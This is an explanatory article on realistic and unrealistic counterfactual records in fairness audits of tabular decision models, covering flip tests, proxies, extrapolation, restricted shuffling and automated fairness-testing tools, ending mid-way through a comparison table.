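# On-manifold and off-manifold counterfactuals in fairness audits

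## Realistic and unrealistic test records: what the terms mean

A fairness audit of a decision-making model checks whether the model's output depends on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such models to score people, each represented by a row of data with one column per feature. A common audit changes the protected attribute in a person's row, leaves every other column alone and runs the model again. But other columns often depend on the protected attribute, so the altered row may not describe a realistic person.

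*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Adult census data, a public table that researchers use to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The original row describes a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and has "Husband" in the relationship column.

| Sex | Relationship | Other columns | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
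| Male | Husband | unchanged | above $50,000 |
| Female | Husband | unchanged | below $50,000 |
| Female | Wife | unchanged | above $50,000 |

The third row suggests that a real wife with this job and these hours would not be penalized, but an auditor who stopped at the second row would conclude that the model marks down women like this one. Yu and colleagues count this case as a false positive, which we will call a false alarm. A false alarm is a test result that shows unequal treatment real people would not face. A missed case is the opposite error, a test result that shows equal treatment when the model treats real people unequally.

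Let a be the protected attribute, x all the other features and f the model. The flip test compares f(a, x) with f(a′, x), where a′ is another value of the attribute and x stays fixed. A difference establishes direct use, meaning that the model depends on the protected attribute itself. In the census example, the model clearly uses the sex column, even if this would make no noticeable difference to any real woman.

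The counterpart is the record the auditor compares with the original, whether made or found. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, allow x to change when the change in a requires it, so their counterpart for a husband is a wife. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, surveyed 100 papers and found that most techniques for generating test records instead require pairs that differ only in the protected attribute. They doubt that such pairs are always natural.

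### Two ways off the data manifold

Research on tabular data usually assumes that the rows of a table are independent draws from an unknown joint distribution over its columns, as Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025) state in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*. Here that distribution is p(a, x), which describes how often each combination of values occurs in the population the model serves. The data manifold is the region of possible records where real people are found. A record is on-manifold if its combination of features occurs in that region or plausibly could, and off-manifold if the combination is impossible or very rare.

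A flipped record is impossible if it breaks a domain rule, a dependency that every valid record must obey. For example, a parent must have at least one child and, in an example from Stoian and colleagues, a patient's minimum haemoglobin level cannot exceed the maximum. A record that breaks such a rule has p(a, x) = 0.

Other flipped records are possible but improbable. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of US zip codes, which correlate with race because of residential segregation. Changing an applicant's race but keeping the zip code produces a person "who may not exist statistically". A model can't harm a parent without children, because no such person can exist, but a Black applicant from an almost entirely white zip code may well apply, and anti-discrimination law protects that applicant as much as anyone.

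How far a flip moves a record can be written down. Since p(a, x) = p(x) p(a | x), the flipped record's frequency relative to the original's is

p(a′, x) / p(a, x) = p(a′ | x) / p(a | x).

Suppose postcode is the only column related to race, and 98 per cent of a postcode's residents are white and 2 per cent Black. Flipping a white resident's race then gives a record about one-fiftieth as common as the original. In a postcode with equal numbers of each, the ratio of the flipped record's frequency to the original's is one, so the flipped record is just as realistic. If the flip breaks a domain rule, the ratio is zero. This ratio is more useful than the flipped record's probability alone, because in a table with a dozen columns most exact combinations are rare even among real people.

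So "off-manifold" is a matter of degree, and any cut-off is the auditor's choice. What counts as off-manifold also depends on the population and the year. Until Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, a woman with a wife would have broken a domain rule in a US state's marriage records, though such records are now ordinary. The rules can be uncertain even within one classroom. When Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to build female counterparts for a male census record, some thought that a person listed as separated could still be listed as a husband or wife.

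A model still returns an output for an off-manifold record, but it does so by extrapolation: the record is unlike those in the training data, so the data do not determine the output.

### Proxies, and why deleting the column fails

The ratio above can also indicate that x contains proxies, which are features that carry information about the protected attribute. When x predicts a well, the flipped record is rare. Yu and colleagues name zip code as a proxy for race and "husband" and "wife" as proxies for gender. If an engineer deletes the sex column from the census table, the model can still infer sex from the word "Husband".

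Chen and colleagues list deleting the protected column among the standard definitions of fairness, under the name "fairness through unawareness", and say its drawback is that it ignores these correlations. Deletion also makes the flip test uninformative. A model without the protected column computes some function g(x), so f(a, x) and f(a′, x) both equal g(x), and every record passes whatever g does.

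A toy hiring program that Akash and colleagues borrow from earlier work shows the consequence. The program takes two inputs, the rank of an applicant's college (lower is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. Ethnicity is not an input, but the code that generates the applicants adds 5 to the college rank of everyone whose ethnicity score is above a threshold.

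For an applicant below the threshold with a college rank of 16 and 13 years of experience, experience minus rank is −3, and the program hires. If the same applicant had been above the threshold, the rank would have been 21 and the difference −8, and the program would have refused. Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants and paired each with a counterpart who had a different ethnicity and a correspondingly adjusted college rank. They found different decisions in 2,250 pairs, or 7.5 per cent, whereas a plain flip test would have found none.

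Whether those 2,250 pairs are missed cases depends on whether college rank is a fair basis for hiring when ethnicity partly determines it. No test record can settle that question. Ethnicity certainly affects college rank in the toy program, because someone wrote that into the code, but an auditor would have to argue that it does so among real applicants.

One common repair has the same problem. An engineer can add a copy of every training record with the protected column flipped and the label unchanged, so that the protected column no longer helps to predict the label. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) points out that the other columns still correlate with the person's original group, and the model may learn to discriminate through them instead.

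### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Writers on fairness call all sorts of altered records counterfactuals, and the word covers at least three different questions.

In the simplest sense, a counterfactual is a pair of test inputs, one an altered version of the other. The auditor can run the model as often as needed, so both outputs can be observed and compared. The comparison yields a fact about the model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) says that a flip in the output captures influence inside the model, not causation in the world.

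A causal claim is about the person, such as what this woman's record would look like, and what would have happened to her application, had she been born male. Her schooling, occupation and hours might all have been different. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, traces the modern treatment to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that such a statement is true if its consequence holds in the closest possible world where its premise holds. The statistician Donald Rubin put the idea in a form that can be applied to data. Each person i has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) under one condition and Y_i(0) under the other, and the causal effect for that person is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Only one of these outcomes ever happens, and the other has to be inferred from assumptions, so a causal counterpart is much harder to defend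 than a row with only the sex flipped.

The third sense is an explanation given to an applicant, such as "with $4,000 more income you would have got the loan". This kind of explanation starts from the outcome the applicant wants and looks for the smallest change that would produce it, whereas a flip test makes a chosen change and observes the outcome. Popoola and Sheppard call this purpose recourse and distinguish it from fairness auditing. To be realistic, the explanation must also propose a change the applicant can make, so it cannot require them to become younger.

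The labels that papers use do not match these distinctions. Chen and colleagues call the plain flip test "causal fairness", although it involves no causal model of the population, and reserve "counterfactual fairness" for a comparison in which features that depend on the protected attribute change with it. Shukla describes counterfactual fairness as holding all other attributes constant, which is the plain flip test. *ComplAI* (2022) uses "counterfactual flip-test" for a method that compares each person with similar people in the other group, without flipping any attribute. An audit's method of building counterparts is therefore a safer guide than its terminology.

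### How to measure realism

Most measures of realism come from work on synthetic data, tables that a program generates to resemble a real one. The simplest is a count of broken domain rules. Stoian and colleagues describe the constraint violation rate, the share of records that break at least one rule. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) instead divides the number of violations by the number of checks. If 20 of 100 records each break one of ten rules, the first measure gives 20 per cent and the second 2 per cent. Both measures cover only the rules that somebody wrote down. Stoian and colleagues warn that records can satisfy every rule and still be statistically unlike the real ones.

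Another measure is the distance from a test record to the closest real record. It is usually used to check privacy, since a very small distance can mean the generator copied a real person's record. It is a poor measure of realism for flip tests because a flipped record differs from its original in only one column, so it scores well even if it describes a female husband. For a record flipped from male to female, the distance to the nearest real record of a woman is a better measure.

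The remaining measures compare whole tables. An auditor can compare the distribution of each column in the test data with that of the same column in the real data, but a match on every column guarantees very little. For example, a table of 100 married people with two columns, sex and relationship, could have two artificial versions. In one, a program draws each column separately from the correct proportions (the expected counts appear below). In the other, an auditor flips everyone's sex.

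| Combination | Real table | Columns drawn separately | Every record flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, husband | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Female, wife | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Female, husband | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Male, wife | 0 | 25 | 50 |

All three tables contain 50 men, 50 women, 50 husbands and 50 wives, so all three pass a column-by-column check. But half the records in the second table and all the records in the third are impossible under the rules of the first. Drawing columns separately replaces p(a, x) with p(a) p(x), which is correct only if the columns are independent.

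Comparing pairs of columns can reveal these faults, but it depends on the measure. A common measure of how strongly two columns are related is mutual information, the average of log[p(a, x) / (p(a) p(x))] over the records. It is 0.69 for the real table and 0 for the separately drawn one, so it detects that fault. It misses the fault in the flipped table, where it is also 0.69, because sex still predicts relationship perfectly, though the wrong way round. Comparing the four cells of each table directly with those of the real table detects both faults.

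A classifier can check all the columns together. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) labels real records 1 and synthetic records 0, trains a classifier to tell them apart and tests it on records held back from training. Accuracy near 0.5 means that the classifier can hardly distinguish them, which could be because the synthetic records are realistic or because the classifier is too simple. *TabGen-ICL* (2025) uses logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each column. Fitted to the real and flipped tables above, with one term for sex and one for relationship, it would do no better than chance, while a decision tree that split on sex and then on relationship could classify every record correctly.

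In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) counted how many flipped records from several public datasets still satisfied rules that an algorithm had mined from the data. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, 100 per cent of the records still satisfied the rules after race was flipped, and 99.4 per cent did after sex was flipped. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 45 per cent for sex and 43 per cent for age.

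The German result seems odd because the highest mutual information that Dahal and Kacker list between sex and any other column in that dataset is only 0.04, well below their threshold of 0.1 for a strong relationship. The broken rules may involve several columns at once, which a pairwise measure would miss. Or some of the rules may be coincidences in a table with only 1,000 rows. The number of columns probably matters too, because the credit table has 20 and COMPAS has eight, and contradictions have fewer places to appear in a shorter record.

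## How a model behaves on combinations it never saw in training

Contradictory test records can harm an audit because the model may not score them sensibly. For example, if the training records contain no female husbands, nothing in training makes the model give a female husband the score of a wife.

### Fifty husbands and fifty wives

Suppose 50 husbands, all men, and 50 wives, all women, apply for loans, and no other column in the data distinguishes them. The lender might use any of three models.

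| Model | Rule | Real applicants it approves | Decisions that change when sex alone flips | Decisions that change when sex and relationship switch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve men | the 50 husbands | 100 | 100 |
| B | approve husbands | the 50 husbands | 0 | 100 |
| C | approve male husbands and female wives | all 100 | 100 | 0 |

A and B both refuse every woman, so no applicant could tell them apart. But the flip test finds the maximum possible discrimination in A and none in B, because changing a wife's sex column to "male" leaves her listed as a wife, and B still refuses her. If refusing all women is unfair, the test misses the unfairness in B. It also raises a false alarm for C, which approves every applicant but refuses female husbands and male wives, and every flipped record is one or the other.

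Switching relationship along with sex turns each husband into a wife like the 50 real ones, and each wife into a husband. Models A and B now fail alike and C passes, which matches how the three models treat the real applicants. Akash and colleagues use this kind of counterpart.

The plain flip test is still right about direct use, since A and C read the sex column and B does not.

The training data also can't determine whether the lender ends up with A or B. Two yes-or-no columns allow four combinations, but only two occur among the applicants. Four models therefore approve the husbands and refuse the wives, one for each way of deciding the other two combinations. The flip test changes 0, 50 or 100 decisions, depending on which of the four models the lender has.

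If the model gives scores, the range is unlimited. Let m be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let h be 1 for a husband and 0 for a wife, and let the model be

score = w·m + (1 − w)·h.

Every real applicant has m = h, so husbands score 1 and wives score 0 whatever the value of w. Flipping a husband's sex lowers his score by w, which could be any number. The learning method determines w, for reasons unrelated to the applicants. A regression that penalizes large coefficients divides the weight equally, so w = ½. A decision tree splits on one of the two columns and then gains nothing from splitting on the other, so w is 0 or 1.

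A random seed may determine which column a tree splits on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two features carry the same information, retraining with a new seed reverses their importance ranking up to half the time. In their example, a credit model's most important feature switches between income and debt-to-income ratio over 20 retrainings. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They measured importance with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) criticizes SHAP's usual reliance on unrealistic records as uncontrolled. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models stabilizes the ranking, though features that carry the same information then tie.

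Instability across seeds matters even when a lender uses one model at a time, because lenders retrain. If a lender replaces model A with model B next quarter, the flip test will stop detecting discrimination, even though every woman is still refused.

This does not depend on the example being so small. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) notes that, in general, models fitted to the same data with similarly good test results disagree where they extrapolate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that matches the truth on all real data but differs from it elsewhere. The model has zero test error, yet an explanation that uses its predictions from the region where it differs can be badly wrong.

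In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) give a small function that works like model C. It takes three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 for the one combination that cannot occur and 0 for the seven that can. Their measure assigns importance to all three features if the impossible combination counts as data, and to none if it doesn't. They also point out that an algorithm can be unfair to real people and still earn a fair rating through its outputs on unrealistic records.

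### A simulation with a known answer

In a real audit it is hard to say how much of a flip test's result comes from extrapolation, because nobody knows the correct output for a person who cannot exist. In a simulation the researcher can calculate it, having written the true equation. The relevant simulations come from work on feature importance, where a common method is to shuffle one column among the records, leave the other columns in place, and measure how much the model's error rises. Like a flip, shuffling can produce impossible records, and Mase and colleagues give the example of people who graduated from high school before they were born.

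Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran a test case that the statisticians Hooker, Mentch and Zhou had designed. It has ten features and the equation

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0·X₆ + 0.5·X₇ + 0.8·X₈ + 1.2·X₉ + 1.5·X₁₀ + ε,

where each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is a little random noise. Only X₁ and X₂ are correlated, with a strength ρ that the researcher sets. For a model that has learned the equation perfectly, shuffling a feature with coefficient β raises the mean squared error by β²/6, because two independent draws between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. X₁ should therefore score 0.1667 and X₁₀ 0.375.

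Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 2,000 records, and repeated the experiment 50 times. At ρ = 0, all three gave roughly the right scores. At ρ = 0.9, the regression and the network still scored X₁ and X₂ near 0.1667, but the forest gave them higher scores and ranked them higher. In the original experiment, the machine learning models generally favoured the correlated pair as ρ rose, so the network's accuracy in the rerun may not be reliable.

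The regression and the network did well because the true relationship is a straight line in every feature. Both had learned it almost exactly, explaining about 99 per cent of the variation in Y, so extending the line into a region with no training data gives the right answer. The forest explained 85 per cent. Each of its trees scores a record by averaging the outcomes of the training records in the same leaf (the group of records at the end of a branch), and at ρ = 0.9 hardly any training records combine a high X₁ with a low X₂. The correlated pair also forms one strong signal, so the trees split on it more often and the forest reproduces its effect more fully than the effects of the other features.

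Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, show how the distortion grows with the correlation between features. In one of their simulations, three features had a correlation of 0.75 with one another, three more had a correlation of 0.25, and the rest were independent. Shuffling greatly inflated the importance of the 0.75 group but barely affected that of the 0.25 group. They measured the inflation against a restricted form of shuffling, which has its own bias (discussed below), so extrapolation may not explain all of it.

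Foote and Krizanc measure extrapolation directly. For each shuffled record, they take the average distance to the training records that share its leaves, then compare it with the distance that results from shuffling a column of pure noise. The method flagged two features that lie on a circle, X₁ = sin θ and X₂ = cos θ, which are uncorrelated even though each nearly determines the other. An auditor of a random forest could compute the same distance for flipped records if the table isn't too wide, since the test weakened as the number of columns grew from 10 to 250.

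Real data can produce far larger errors. Borgonovo and colleagues also used the Boston housing table, which has 506 records and an average house value of 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). Shuffling the column for land zoned for large lots raised the squared error of a linear regression by about 220. Predicting the average value for every house would have given a squared error of only about 84, the variance of the house values. The regression predicted −1,000 for one unrealistic version of a house worth 8.8.

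Unlike the regression in the simulation, this one included products of pairs of features, and a product can become extremely large when it combines two values that never occur together. The forest, which had done worst in the simulation, was much less affected here because its predictions are averages of real house values and can't fall outside their range. So one can't make a general list of learners that are safe to test on unrealistic records. Test accuracy doesn't identify the safe ones either, because the regression fitted held-out data best of the three models.

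### Shuffling within the limits of the data

As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features do not explain.

1. Convert every column to normal scores. Each value gives way to the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96.
2. Predict each record's X₁ score from its scores on the other features, using a flexible regression curve.
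3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. What remains is the residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the records, and add each one to the prediction for the record that receives it.
5. Convert the new scores back to the original units by rank.

When ρ = 0.9, a record whose X₂ score is 2.0 has a predicted X₁ score of 1.8. If it receives a residual of −0.4, its new X₁ score is 1.4, which is the 92nd percentile, so X₁ becomes 0.92. Free shuffling could just as well have given it 0.05. Converting to ranks matters because residuals shuffled in the original units can push a value outside the range of the data.

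The new records follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that the columns jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution once each is converted to normal scores. Many tables won't meet this condition. On Foote and Krizanc's circle, the sign of X₁ is independent of X₂, so the prediction in step 2 is always zero, the residual is the entire score, and the restricted shuffle becomes a free one.

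The simulation was designed to meet the condition. At ρ = 0.9, the correct score for X₁ under restricted shuffling is 0.0332. The regression and the network produced scores very close to this, while the forest's scores varied more. In the Boston table, the score for large-lot zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72, and the score for the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a variant based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that keep the original features' relationships with the other columns. Under the same copula condition, its records should be just as realistic, but it left the zoning score at 54. The gap between 54 and 0.72 suggests that the housing data don't satisfy the condition, or that 506 records are too few to estimate what the methods need. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, in general, keeping test records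 on the data manifold takes an additional model, which someone also has to check.

Restricted shuffling has another cost, which is visible in the simulation. The coefficient of X₁ is 1 whatever the correlation, yet its "correct" score drops from 0.1667 to 0.0332, about a fifth, when ρ goes from 0 to 0.9. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to exactly this. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ in a linear model, they show that the restricted importance of each one is

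β²(1 − ρ²),

which shrinks to zero as the correlation becomes perfect. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, both features score 0.19. An independent feature with half their coefficient would score 0.25 and rank first.

Hooker and colleagues still prefer restricted shuffling, but Zhu and Apley consider understated importance as worrying as extrapolation. The disagreement is partly about what importance means. A low score for a near-duplicate feature is acceptable if importance means what the feature adds beyond the others, but not if it means what the model does with the feature, which is usually what a fairness auditor wants to know.

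### What carries over to fairness tests

The warning about extrapolation applies more strongly to flip tests than to shuffling. In a table with equal numbers of men and women, shuffling the sex column leaves about half the records with the sex they had, whereas a flip test changes every one. Auditors often only assume that the flipped records are realistic. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) lists among its limitations the assumption that flipping the protected attribute gives a valid record.

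The size of the errors in permutation importance doesn't predict the size of the errors in a fairness test, because permutation importance averages the loss of accuracy over a whole table, while a fairness test compares two outputs for one person. A forest can inflate the importance of X₁ without producing any particular number of false alarms, and a small average effect may hide large differences for a few people.

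Restricted shuffling carries over to fairness audits worst of all. Among the 100 loan applicants, shuffling sex within the limits of the data means exchanging it among husbands, who are all men, and among wives, who are all women. Nothing changes, so all three models score zero, including A, which decides on sex alone. In Zhu and Apley's formula, this is the case ρ = 1. The better the other columns predict sex, the less able a restricted shuffle is to detect that the model uses it, so the test is weakest on tables full of proxies, where an auditor most needs it to work. The joint switch in the example also stays on the data manifold, but it works because it changes relationship and sex together, whereas the restricted shuffle keeps relationship fixed and therefore cannot change sex.

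Zhu and Apley's alternative avoids both problems for numerical features by changing a feature in small steps near real records. It could work for age, but a column with only two values has no step smaller than switching from one value to the other.

Even a perfect measure of the protected attribute's importance could not show that a model is fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that in a linear model with independent features, zero importance for the protected attribute coincides with equal treatment. With dependent features, it need not. For example, suppose the protected attribute is Z = X₁² and the model uses only X₁, which can be −2, 0 or 2. The model gives everyone with Z = 0 a middling score and people with Z = 4 either a high or a low one, so a lender that approves only high scores approves nobody with Z = 0. Yet Z has zero importance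 and, if −2 and 2 are equally common, zero correlation with X₁.

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, adapt the method to fairness more directly. They shuffle a feature or leave it out, retrain the model, and measure how much the disparity between groups changes. Because the new model trains on the altered table, it doesn't have to extrapolate. When they left features out of the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute, they found that "Relationship: Husband" harmed fairness most. This supports treating the column as a proxy, but the result describes retrained models, not the model a lender already uses to assess applicants.

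Retraining can miss proxies too. If the lender drops the relationship column and trains again, the new model can use sex to refuse the same 50 women, so relationship appears to have done no harm. Little and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffling score may understate the importance of a feature correlated with others, and suggest shuffling several related features at once.

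## Automated fairness testers on census and credit records

Software engineers have built tools that search for records on which a trained model fails a flip test, without changing the model. They treat each failing record as a bug. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) state the goal as finding as many of these records as possible. This goal does not require the records to be realistic.

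### From random draws to guided search

*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, the first of these tools. Themis gives every unprotected column a random value, runs the model on the resulting record with different values of the protected attribute, and compares the outputs. According to Chen and colleagues, it reports the share of records whose output changed and the difference between groups in how often the output was favourable. Both figures are calculated from the random records, which may not resemble the applicants.

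The relationship column in the Adult census table has six values, including husband and wife. If Themis draws each value with equal probability, a third of its records describe a husband or a wife. It tests each of these records once as a man and once as a woman, so a third of its pairs contain a female husband or a male wife. When Yu and colleagues plotted the relationship column for the women in the real table, "husband" had no density.

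Random draws are also slow to find failures when failures are rare. Aequitas, which followed in 2018, therefore searches in two stages. It first draws random records until some fail the flip test. It then makes small changes to the unprotected columns of those records and repeats the test, on the theory that a model which treats similar inputs alike will also discriminate on records similar to the ones that failed.

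Suppose the first stage finds a failing record for a clerk who works 40 hours a week. Aequitas might change the hours to 41 and flip the record's protected attribute again. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) explains that Aequitas keeps, for each unprotected column, the probability that changing it will produce another failure. Aequitas uses the same probabilities for every record, although hours may matter for a clerk and not for a farmer.

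Later tools mostly keep the two stages and improve how the search is guided. SG approximates the model with a decision tree and works out inputs that reach different branches of the tree. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates promising records. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use information from inside neural networks. ADF, for instance, changes a record along the gradient, the direction in which small changes move the output fastest, until the record is near the boundary between the two decisions.

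In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) improved the starting points for the search. They flip the protected column throughout the training data, leave the labels unchanged and train a second, mirror-image model. Records on which the two models disagree become candidate starting points. If the protected attribute has two values and the learning method treats them alike, the mirror model's output for a record is the original model's output for the flipped record, so comparing the two models is equivalent to a flip test. Starting from these candidates, four existing tools found 3,038 failures on average, up from 1,803.

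### Why a failure count favours unrealistic records

Ma and colleagues define the search space as every possible combination of column values. Du and Chen put this at 4.81 billion combinations for the Adult table, or about 106,000 for each of its 45,222 records. Many of the combinations missing from the table are plausible, but a tool that counts failures gives equal weight to failures on implausible ones.

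Let d(a, x) be 1 if flipping the record (a, x) changes the output and 0 if it doesn't. The share of applicants whose result depends on the protected attribute is then

Σ p(a, x) · d(a, x),

where the sum runs over all possible records. A failure count adds up d(a, x) over the records the tool has tried and leaves out p(a, x), so a combination that describes a thousand applicants counts the same as one that describes nobody.

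Suppose one lender's model fails the flip test on 200 combinations of values that together describe 5 per cent of its applicants, while another lender's model fails on a million combinations that match no applicant. The failure count makes the second model look thousands of times worse. The search's local stage adds to the problem, because an unrealistic failure usually has unrealistic neighbours, and the tool counts each neighbour that fails as another success.

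A model doesn't necessarily fail more often on unrealistic records. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how often neural networks failed on randomly sampled records and on the records in the original tables.

| Table and protected attribute | Random records that fail | Original records that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.13% | 16.31% |
| Adult, age | 10.72% | 26.92% |
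| German credit, sex | 14.09% | 15.50% |
| German credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.79% | 27.94% |
| Medical expenditure, sex | 7.78% | 11.72% |

The real records failed more often than the random combinations in every row. A tool like Themis, which reports a failure rate, could therefore have understated how many people in these tables are affected by the protected attribute. A tool that reports a count of failures could still have produced an alarming number from the same models. One likely reason for the lower failure rate is that random combinations are often far from the decision boundary, where changing one column doesn't change the prediction.

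The figures for age are also high because a record fails if *any* other value of the protected attribute changes the decision, and age has dozens of other values while sex in these tables has one. Some of those ages will contradict the rest of the record, so even the right-hand column can contain false alarms.

### A hundred census cases checked by hand

Yu and colleagues tried to measure how often the plain flip test gets individual cases wrong. Their tool, FairLay-ML, generates test cases much as Themis does, and also lets the user edit a record and run the model again. They drew 100 random cases from those it generated for the Adult table, with sex as the protected attribute. They adjusted the related columns by hand to make each counterpart natural, and compared the results with those of the plain flip.

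They report a false positive rate of 20.4 per cent and a false negative rate of 27.5 per cent. They don't give the underlying counts, but these can be inferred. The false positive rate and the true negative rate, 79.6 per cent, add up to 100 per cent, so the false positive rate must be a share of the cases that were really equal. By the same reasoning, the false negative rate is a share of the cases that were really unequal. The only split of 100 cases that gives both rates is 49 equal cases with 10 false positives and 51 unequal cases with 14 false negatives.

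| | Unequal with a natural counterpart | Equal with a natural counterpart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip changes the result | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Flip doesn't change the result | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

If this reconstruction is right, 10 of the 47 alarms were false, and 14 of the 53 cases that passed should have been flagged. The test missed slightly more cases than it wrongly flagged, though critics of testing with unrealistic records tend to talk about false alarms.

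Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 11 to 34 per cent for the false positive rate and from about 17 to 41 per cent for the false negative rate. They account only for sampling error, not for errors in the hand-made counterparts or for how much the rates might change with another model or table.

The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on how common real discrimination is. About half the cases in this sample were really unequal. If only 50 of 1,000 cases were, and the two error rates stayed the same, the flip test would catch about 36 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 194 of the other 950. About five in six alarms would then be false.

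One of the false positives is the 80-hour-a-week cleaner from the first section, whose record got a low-income prediction as a female husband but not as a wife. A model that treats each combination of sex and relationship separately, like model C among the loan applicants, could produce this result. So could a much simpler model that adds up points, for example one that gives one point for being male, three for "wife" and two for any other relationship, and predicts a high income at three points or more.

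| Sex | Relationship | Points | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Husband | 3 | high |
| Female | Husband | 2 | low |
| Female | Wife | 3 | high |
| Male | Unmarried | 3 | high |
| Female | Unmarried | 2 | low |

The first three rows match the cleaner's results. This model penalizes women but offsets the penalty for wives through the relationship column. Unmarried women get no such offset, and for them the flip test compares two realistic people. An auditor who dismissed the cleaner's case as a false alarm and looked no further would miss the model's discrimination against unmarried women. The three reported predictions can't show whether the tested model worked this way, but flipping sex in some unmarried people's records would.

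### Seventeen students build counterparts

Yu and colleagues also tested whether people can build natural counterparts themselves. They gave 17 students at the University of Texas at El Paso a male census record with a favourable prediction. The students had to change the sex to female, adjust up to seven other features, and look for a version that received an unfavourable prediction. Nine succeeded, making between two and seven changes.

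Other students then reviewed the nine counterparts, giving 12 assessments. They accepted every counterpart as valid, meaning that such a person could exist. But in six of the 12 assessments, they judged the counterpart too different from the original, for instance because the student who made it had changed the level of education. Besides the disagreement over separated spouses, some students objected that a counterpart with a new country of origin was no longer close to the original.

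Most of the students tried changing the person's race to Black, because they expected it to affect the prediction. The resulting record may be realistic, but the comparison no longer isolates sex. If a white man gets a favourable result and a Black woman with less education gets an unfavourable one, the difference could come from sex, race or education. The students' instructions were to find a counterpart that reversed the decision, which encouraged such changes. An auditor could avoid this problem by choosing which columns may change, and how, before seeing any output.

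### Latent Imitator

Xiao and colleagues built Latent Imitator to find failures among more natural records. They say earlier tools ignore real-world constraints and can produce cases such as a loan to a ten-year-old. Latent Imitator uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an artificial record. The second network learns to distinguish artificial records from real ones, while the generator learns to produce records that the second network classifies as real.

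The list of random numbers is called a latent vector, written z, and the set of all such vectors is the latent space. Nearby points tend to give similar records, so a tool such as Latent Imitator can move through the space and still get records that resemble the training data.

1. Train the generator on the original table, which took 13 minutes on average.
2. Draw a million latent vectors, turn each into a record and run the model under test on all of them.
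3. Keep the vectors whose records the model classified with a confidence above 0.7, and resample them to get 50,000 for each decision.
4. Fit a flat surface w·z + b = 0 that separates the two decisions as well as possible. This is the surrogate boundary, a rough copy of the model's real decision boundary.
5. Move each of the million vectors straight to the surrogate boundary.
6. Add two probes, one a short distance to either side of the boundary.
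7. Turn the three points into records and flip the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first failure.

Step 5 takes a single calculation. If w and b are first divided by the length of w, the new point is

z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.

For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The point z = (3, 4) has w·z + b = 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4, so it lies four units from the boundary. Subtracting 4w gives z₀ = (0.6, 0.8), which is on the boundary. The probes are z₀ ± 0.3w, or (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

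The boundary is a good place to search because the model's score there is close to the decision threshold, so even a small effect of sex or race can change the decision. The probes allow for errors in the surrogate, since the real boundary is probably curved and may lie slightly to one side of the surrogate's. On the Adult table, replacing the fitted surface with a random one cut the average number of failures found from 56,637 to 8,418. Testing only z₀, without the probes, found 38,974 failures for sex, compared with 86,065 for the full method.

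Xiao and colleagues compared their tool with Aequitas, SG, ExpGA, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair on four public datasets. Each tool had a limit of one hour and one million test cases. These are the results for a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Tool | Failures found | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 3,484 | 50.5% |
| SG | 1,806 | 43.2% |
| ADF | 11,540 | 63.8% |
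| EIDIG | 12,503 | 63.5% |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 63.9% |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 41.2% |
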